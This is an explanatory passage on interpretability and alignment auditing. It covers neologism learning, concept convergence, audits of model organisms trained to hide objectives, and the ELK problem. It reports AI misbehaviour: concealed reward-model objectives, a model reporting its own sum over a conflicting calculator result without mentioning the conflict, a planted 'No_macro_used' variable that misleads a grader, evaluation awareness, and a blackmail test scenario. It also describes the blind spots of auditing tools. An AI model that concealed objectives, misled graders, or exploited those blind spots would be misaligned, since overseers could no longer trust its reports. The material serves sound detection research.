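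Only the third experiment was meant to teach the researchers something from the model, and its finding was not new. They could already see from the scores that refusals were often the lowest-scoring answers.

### Asking the model what a word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a newer Gemma model to explain the words it had learned, a method they call *self-verbalization*. In an early experiment, they trained a word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", which looked like a mistake. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. They call words like "lack" *machine-only synonyms*.

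Putting a description in the new word's place is their test of whether the description is right, which they call *plug-in evaluation*. The score is

(result with the description − usual result) / (result in the training examples − usual result).

The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" scores (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or about 65%. To get longer descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini turn the replies into one instruction.

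| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A description can do well on this test without being accurate. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, but it never mentions giving a false answer. Its instructions are to reply with random words, cut sentences short and make spelling mistakes. Gibberish and confident falsehoods both count as wrong, but an auditor would want to know which to expect.

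Some of the synonyms may also come from the embedding that training started with. The word for wrong answers and the "like" word both began as copies of "single". Gemma's synonyms for the first were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini", and its synonyms for the second included "solitary" and "lone". The longer descriptions have a different weakness, because Gemma's replies to the questions can themselves show the behaviour. The researchers suspect that Gemini noticed how often "like" appeared in the replies and based its description on that. Such a description would come from Gemini's reading of the replies rather than from Gemma's account of itself.

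Hewitt acknowledges in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that nobody has worked out when self-verbalization succeeds. It may be less reliable for concepts less closely tied to particular words.

The concept closest to M minus H was "likely", which describes a response that Gemini would give a higher probability than a reference response. People can't tell whether a response is likely by reading it. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time when asked with a new word and 28% when given five examples in the prompt. For short answers, which are easy to recognise, the examples worked better (92% against 74%). New words may therefore be most useful where people can't easily say what they want. But the plug-in scores cover only the seven simpler concepts, so they don't show whether Gemma could explain "likely" in English.

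### Long descriptions and complete maps

One objection is that people don't need new words, because a long enough description in ordinary language can express anything. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible but think it would be impractical, like having to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. In the follow-up, long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words on average, which gives the objection some support. However, English already has words for flattery and refusals, so a concept with no English name would be a harder test.

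Others hope for a complete map of a model's circuits that would explain every decision. Hewitt and colleagues argue that this map would become unmanageable as models grow. They add that biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't meaningfully understand it. Researchers might also get different maps of the same model, because autoencoder dictionaries change so much with the random seed.

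### Will models converge on human concepts?

New words would matter less if models came to share human concepts, but Hewitt and colleagues doubt this will happen. They expect adversarial examples to persist, and they think superhuman systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold will widen the gap between human and machine concepts.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth is more optimistic. To predict what a gearbox will do, an engineer needs the angle of each gear but not the positions of its atoms, because the atoms' individual effects average out before reaching the rest of the machine. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most physical systems have short summaries like this, that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones.

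In the discussion of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro*, one commenter objects that even human cultures and academic fields divide the world differently, and that an abstraction can be useful without being the only useful one. Another thinks the hypothesis is more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", which probably depends on social instincts that humans happened to evolve. Wentworth replies that minds need not use all the same abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are distinct enough that two people who share one mean the same thing by it, which would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. The review *Natural Abstractions* formalises proofs of several of his theoretical results but criticises the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

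Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two models, they check whether both treat the same items as similar. Suppose a vision model places a photograph of a lion nearest to photographs of a tiger, a leopard and a cub, while a language model places the lion's caption nearest to the captions for the tiger, a zoo and a king. The models share one neighbour out of three, so they score 0.33 on this item.

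Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

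But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16. With ten neighbours per item and 1,024 items, unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1023). The agreement is well above chance, but even the best pair shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also say that special-purpose systems might not converge. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are special-purpose, so Hewitt and colleagues could be right about them even if general models do converge.

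Part of the trend may come from how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, note that some scores rise with the number of values in each activation, even for unrelated models. Taking the best match over all pairs of layers also favours deeper models. They shuffled the pairing of images and captions to estimate the scores expected by chance, then counted only similarity above that level. With this correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours. They conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which things are close together, but not in how far apart they are.

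This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the best match over layers can itself remove the trend in overall geometry, so they consider global convergence an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models are most alike in how they process input and differ more in the later stages that produce an answer. By its measure, untrained models were more similar (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity comes from their shared design.

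All these studies compare models with other models. Models can match one another and still differ from people, as the copied networks of Crawford and colleagues did.

### Measured agreement with people

Direct comparisons show substantial agreement between models and people on everyday concepts. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for neurons in Pythia models that distinguish sentences about a concept, such as "cat", from other sentences. They treated two concepts as similar if they shared many of these neurons. Over 1,000 pairs of words, the correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.70 for the smallest model, 0.77 for one with a billion parameters and 0.79 for one with 12 billion. The correlation between people was 0.84. The small difference between the two larger models gives little support to the idea that scale will close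 the remaining gap. Of the neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% also responded to "animal", compared with 8% or less in the control comparisons.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues in which people and two AI models made 4.7 million judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. For each group, 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related", could summarise the judgements, and the models' dimensions aligned closely with people's. Agreement is weaker for figurative language. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models resemble people less than people resemble one another, including on sarcasm and recent slang.

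These results count against the view that human and machine concepts have little in common. But the researchers chose the words and objects in advance, so their tests could not have found a concept that only the model has. A model could also represent cats as more like dogs than like cars, as people do, and still differ from people in which animals it classifies as cats.

### Using a word without defining it

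People might have a reliable word for a machine concept but be unable to define it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. They think the most useful new words name things just beyond what people already know.

Wentworth's comments suggest how such a word could lead to understanding. People can talk and learn about the DNA sequences typical of trees, even though nobody could hold one in mind. When microscopes showed that wood is made of cells, people kept the word "tree" and learned more about what it referred to. A word for a machine concept could likewise give researchers something to investigate before they can define it.

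People rarely define the words they understand best, either. Someone who understands "dog" can recognise an unfamiliar breed and predict roughly how the animal will behave. By that standard, a person understands *good*ₘ if they can tell which of two new answers Gemma would rate higher. The neologism experiments measured how the words changed the model's answers, which is evidence of control rather than understanding. Someone could ask for "lack" answers without knowing why they come out short or what else the word might change.

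The chess study tested the grandmasters' own moves instead, although its concepts had no names. To test whether people understand a new word, researchers could show them answers the model gave with and without the word, then ask them to sort answers they hadn't seen.

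## Auditing a model that hides its objective

Auditors looking for dangerous behaviour in an AI model often don't know what form it will take. To find out which tools help, researchers build *model organisms*, models they train to misbehave. Because the researchers chose the fault, they can tell whether an auditor has found it.

### A planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from *reward models*, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, some harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and some harmful, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues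 then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

The other five tested what the model had learned. If it had learned only 47 habits, it would ignore them, but if it had learned to please reward models, it would act on them too. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and found that it also acted on preferences held back from training.

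One invented preference encouraged secrecy, because reward models supposedly gave very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour. After extra training against confessing, the rebuilt model almost never revealed its objective, even when the automated questioner already had this information.

Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams who did not know its objective. Three teams could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it did not find the objective. This is good evidence that access matters, but the training data contained a written account of the preferences, which few real auditors could expect to find.

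### Repeating the audit with software

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to compare tools. Researchers therefore turned to auditing agents, which are language models that question the target model, use tools and write a report. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent found the planted objective 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%, partly because single agents tended to stick to their first idea.

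*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one trained on text that left out the Oxford documents. The first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating documents. The second may have lacked the right feature because the concept was too rare in its training text, as with the London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary.

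The Llama replication by Sheshadri and colleagues complicates this. They used an ordinary autoencoder that had never trained on the documents, and found a feature that was active on mentions of the Oxford study and where the model acted on several of the preferences, such as adding needless decimal places or recommending films. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology. Anyone labelling it from ordinary text would probably have called it "technical content", and an auditor relying on that false label would have missed what they needed. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

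Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the audit with a *natural language autoencoder*, in which one copy of a language model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. They trained the autoencoder on general text that did not include the Oxford documents. They ran the auditing agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it lacked knowledge of the original experiment. To win, the agent had to show that the target had learned that its odd behaviors matched documented reward-model biases.

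| Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Internals and training data | All succeeded |
| One human team | Prompts only | Failed |
| Anthropic's 2025 agent | Chat, data analysis and interpretability tools | 13% of runs, or 42% with combined findings |
| 2026 agent with natural language autoencoder | No training data | 12–15% of runs |
| 2026 agent with other tools | No training data | Under 3% of runs |

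The last two rates come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They can be compared with each other but not with the 13%, because the agents and grading rules differed.

In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and read descriptions of the model's activations across the answer. Some of these identified the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the model's other odd habits. The descriptions helped the agent see what the habits had in common, but did not help it find more of them.

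The success depended on which layer the researchers read. They chose one just before the middle of the model, where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. When a natural language autoencoder was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier study to guide the choice of layer, and training autoencoders for several layers takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training for one layer took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

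Repeating an investigation can help make up for a 13% success rate, but only if auditors can recognise a correct report. If ten investigations each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The auditor would then have to work out which of the ten reports, if any, was correct without already knowing the model's objective.

Sometimes an ordinary text search worked better than any reading of activations. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they looked mostly in the data from later stages, where they expected the fault to originate.

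### A wider range of hidden behaviours

Results from one planted objective are a narrow basis for choosing tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties, and trained them not to disclose it. Their agent was allowed up to ten guesses about each model, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

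With conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools used a second language model to generate many varied prompts, and they raised this above 50% without looking inside the target model. One target praised only people from Anthropic, which the agent usually missed. When the agent had the target write the user's side of a conversation, the target produced lines in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent tried those lines and saw that the target responded differently.

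Tools that read activations gave mixed results, with some striking successes. One group of models subtly argued against AI regulation, which the agent never noticed in conversation. It asked the right questions after seeing a list of the sparse autoencoder features most active on 50 ordinary prompts, which included labels such as "regulatory frameworks". The unsupervised method supplied a familiar topic that the agent had not thought of.

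Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal good evidence without helping the agent. Agents used some tools too rarely, followed false leads, or saw the planted behaviour and took it for an ordinary quirk. A tool's score in isolation is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will audit with it.

Prompting works best when a model's outputs reveal its hidden objective. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answered clinical questions and measured how often each model's written reasoning mentioned its bias. The more often it did, the more often an agent without access to the model's internals found the bias (a rank correlation of 0.79). Biases that the models used without mentioning were the hardest to find this way, so internal evidence would be most valuable for those.

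A probe can supply such evidence, but only for a question somebody has already asked. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) points out that a probe can show whether a model has a misaligned objective but not what the objective is.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Auditors also need to know whether a model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also represent the suspicion internally without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that the engineer is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run the model declined to do so and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations called the situation "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

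Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs in 16 evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, described the activations at those tokens, and counted the response as aware if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the descriptions. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never expressed suspicion in words. The share of responses counted as aware was 16% on a test of whether the model destroys files while coding, 26% on a set of programming problems called SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% on ordinary conversations from Claude's website.

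Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. Across eleven evaluations, rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. Steering the model towards its own representation of being tested raised the measure, and steering away lowered it. The steering result is not fully independent evidence, because the researchers made the steering vector from a prompt that told the model it was in a test. The descriptions may partly have reflected that prompt.

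The percentages are not calibrated. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested, or that it recognises a fifth of the tests. The counting rule alone can change the figure a lot. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently, reading 50 tokens would flag about 5% of responses and reading 100 about 10%. The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, it showed less awareness than the model openly expressed, probably because 50 tokens rarely include the short passage where the model mentions its suspicion. Even tokens next to that passage often showed no sign of it. The figures are useful for comparing evaluations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend.

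*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports similar evidence from another tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation tends to make a model say, now or later. During some evaluations, the list included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies it had not shown before. This result matters more to auditors than the percentages do, because it suggests that recognising a test can change what the test measures.

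The lens also found "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to get high scores from biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. The lens reads only concepts that fit in a single token, and it isn't designed to detect most of the features in the layers it reads.

### Internal evidence in audits before release

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and often before anything in the prompt suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. They doubt that anyone would have thought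 to look for the user's "real" native language with a probe or with a tool that answers questions about activations, which makes this the best example among the audit findings here of a tool revealing something nobody had thought to look for.

Other findings needed more interpretation. Opus 4.6 worked out that a sum came to 491, ran a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only when the model stated the answer and not before. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch rather than that it had planned to deceive. In a separate analysis, they traced the model's features and confirmed that it had computed 491 in advance and relied on that result.

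In a training task that prohibited macros, Mythos Preview used one and added a variable, "No_macro_used", set to "True". Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

These audits show that internal evidence can change what developers learn about a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far developers can trust an audit that finds no problem. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is evidence that audits can catch open sabotage and much weaker evidence that they can catch a model that conceals it.

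### Objectives that nobody has a word for

"Test", "reward", "Russian" and "sabotage" are all human concepts. The planted objectives had to be human concepts too, because researchers wrote them in English before training the models. Finding these objectives shows that a tool can reveal a familiar concept the auditor had not thought of, but it doesn't show that the tool would reveal an objective that has no name.

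A tool that answers in words could omit such an objective from its description or mislabel it with the nearest ordinary phrase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", meaning that the model can't put it into words at all. Their example is a model with a hidden trigger that other methods can detect but that the model may be unable to describe. They have not seen this cause trouble in their own audits, but an audit that relies only on verbal descriptions would be unlikely to reveal it.

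### The guarded diamond

The theoretical worst case comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI system that predicts what cameras will see and chooses actions for which the predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The system would then have the information that something had gone wrong, but the people watching would see only reassuring footage.

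*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the standard ELK example, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the *predictor*, works out what will happen and what the cameras will show. People train another part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state, using cases where they are confident of the answer.

That training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that.

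| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two rows correctly, and both reporters agree with those labels. In the third row people would be fooled, so they can't supply the label that would tell the reporters apart. Adding more examples like the first two doesn't help. This resembles the red triangles problem, where a probe could not separate two properties that always occurred together, but here nobody knows how to label the missing examples.

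The obvious fixes tend to have counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator's answers depend on reality as well as on the camera image. But a simulator could also vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among situations that would look the same on camera.

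*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves a general version of the argument. It defines an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs, and considers training that rewards answers based on what the developers can observe. If the developers' judgements are always correct during training, an honest system and one that predicts those judgements give the same answers and earn the same reward. A training method that uses only behaviour has no basis for preferring the honest one. The two systems' answers differ later, when conditions change and the developers' judgements would be wrong, so no such method can guarantee honesty, even with perfect feedback during training.

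Training may well favour the honest system for other reasons, such as simplicity, so the theorem does not show that dishonest systems are likely. It also does not rule out methods that examine the system's internals, which is why the problem matters to interpretability.

### When the model has no "diamond"

Friedl and colleagues assume that everything in the world has a name and that each question is about one named thing, so the impossibility holds even when people and the AI share a vocabulary. Without a shared vocabulary, the reporter also faces *ontology mismatch*, meaning that the AI's *ontology* (the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world) does not match ours. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a person's.

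Suppose the predictor keeps track of carbon atoms and has no concept that corresponds to "diamond". A reporter that checks whether the atoms are still in the vault would be right about every ordinary theft. But it would still report that the diamond was safe after a fire had turned it into carbon dioxide inside the sealed vault. The reporter would make this mistake because it translated "diamond" into a machine concept that matches the human one only in the cases people tried, not because it was simulating anybody or hiding anything.

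*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows formally that the ambiguity disappears if a linear map can translate the model's features into human ones and the cases people understand are varied enough. For example, let *r* be 1 if the diamond is really there and *c* be 1 if the camera shows it, and let the reporter's answer be *pr* + *qc*, where 1 means yes. An ordinary day (*r* = 1, *c* = 1) requires only that *p* + *q* = 1, and a visible theft (*r* = 0, *c* = 0) fits any *p* and *q*. The translator (*p* = 1, *q* = 0) and the simulator (*p* = 0, *q* = 1) therefore both fit these cases. Adding one case of tampering that people have understood (*r* = 0, *c* = 1, answer 0) forces *q* to be 0, which leaves only the translator.

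So a few staged thefts could achieve what thousands of ordinary days can't. This assumes that a linear translation exists, which may not be true where the model's concepts divide cases differently from ours, as with the burnt diamond.

Other researchers have searched, without using labels, for directions that separate true statements from false ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) treats the success of these searches as evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. That seems fair, but a direction for "true" and a direction for "what people think is true" would look the same on statements whose truth people already know.

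Auditors might also be able to do without the translation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that somebody will fake the picture. Auditors would learn what normally happens inside the model when it predicts a diamond on camera, and raise an alarm when it reaches the same prediction in an unusual way. The alarm needs no concept of a photograph or a thief. But it would also go off for harmless changes, such as a new lamp in the vault, so somebody would still have to find the cause.

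Christiano has argued that a full solution may not be necessary. In a talk that Gerlach announced as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, he planned to show that extracting a model's knowledge would do much to make powerful AI safe to use, even if it worked only in easy cases. In these cases, people can be fairly sure what the model knows and can put it into words. The planted objective was arguably such a case, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their success with it as eliciting latent knowledge.

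Their method avoids one cause of the human simulator, because its main reward is for rebuilding the activation rather than for convincing a person. But human expectations still enter through earlier training, when the describing model learned from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model might be "thinking about" in a given passage. The researchers say this introduces unknown biases. The later training could correct those biases only where a mistaken description makes the activation harder to rebuild. Removing false claims from descriptions harmed the rebuilding less than removing true ones did.

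### What a clean result supports

Auditors who find nothing can claim different things depending on how they looked.

| Method | What a clean result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The model did not show or admit the behaviour in the situations tried | Untried triggers, and good behaviour because the model recognised a test |
| Probe for a named concept | The activations did not resemble the labelled examples of it | Other forms of the concept, and everything nobody named |
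| Sparse autoencoder | No feature with a worrying label was notably active | Missing features, features with exceptions, and wrong labels |
| Natural language autoencoder | No description mentioned the problem at the layer and tokens read | Other layers and tokens, and anything the model can't put into words |
| Jacobian lens | No worrying word ranked highly | Concepts without a single-token word, and processing that the model can't report |

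A probe supports the most precise of these claims because an auditor can measure how often it misses known cases. Nobody can calculate how often the unsupervised methods miss unknown concepts, and model organisms give only a rough guide.

Auditors could make any of these results more informative by also reporting what their method failed to explain. The natural language autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations, leaving 20–40% unexplained. That average is hard to interpret alone, but a change in it could be a useful warning. Suppose the descriptions recover 75% both on everyday coding and when the model reviews its own safety tests. If the second figure fell to 50%, the auditor would have a reason to look more closely at the safety tests, even if every description of them sounded innocent. For a sparse autoencoder, auditors could also list features that have no convincing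 label but change the model's behaviour when switched off.

A report of the unexplained share would be the only part of the audit that could point to a concept without a name. It would raise many false alarms, since unusual text may be hard to reconstruct for harmless reasons. It could also miss a dangerous objective, because a shift that accounts for very little of the variation can still determine what a model does. Researchers could estimate how often each error occurs by measuring the unexplained share in model organisms when the planted behaviour is active and when it isn't.
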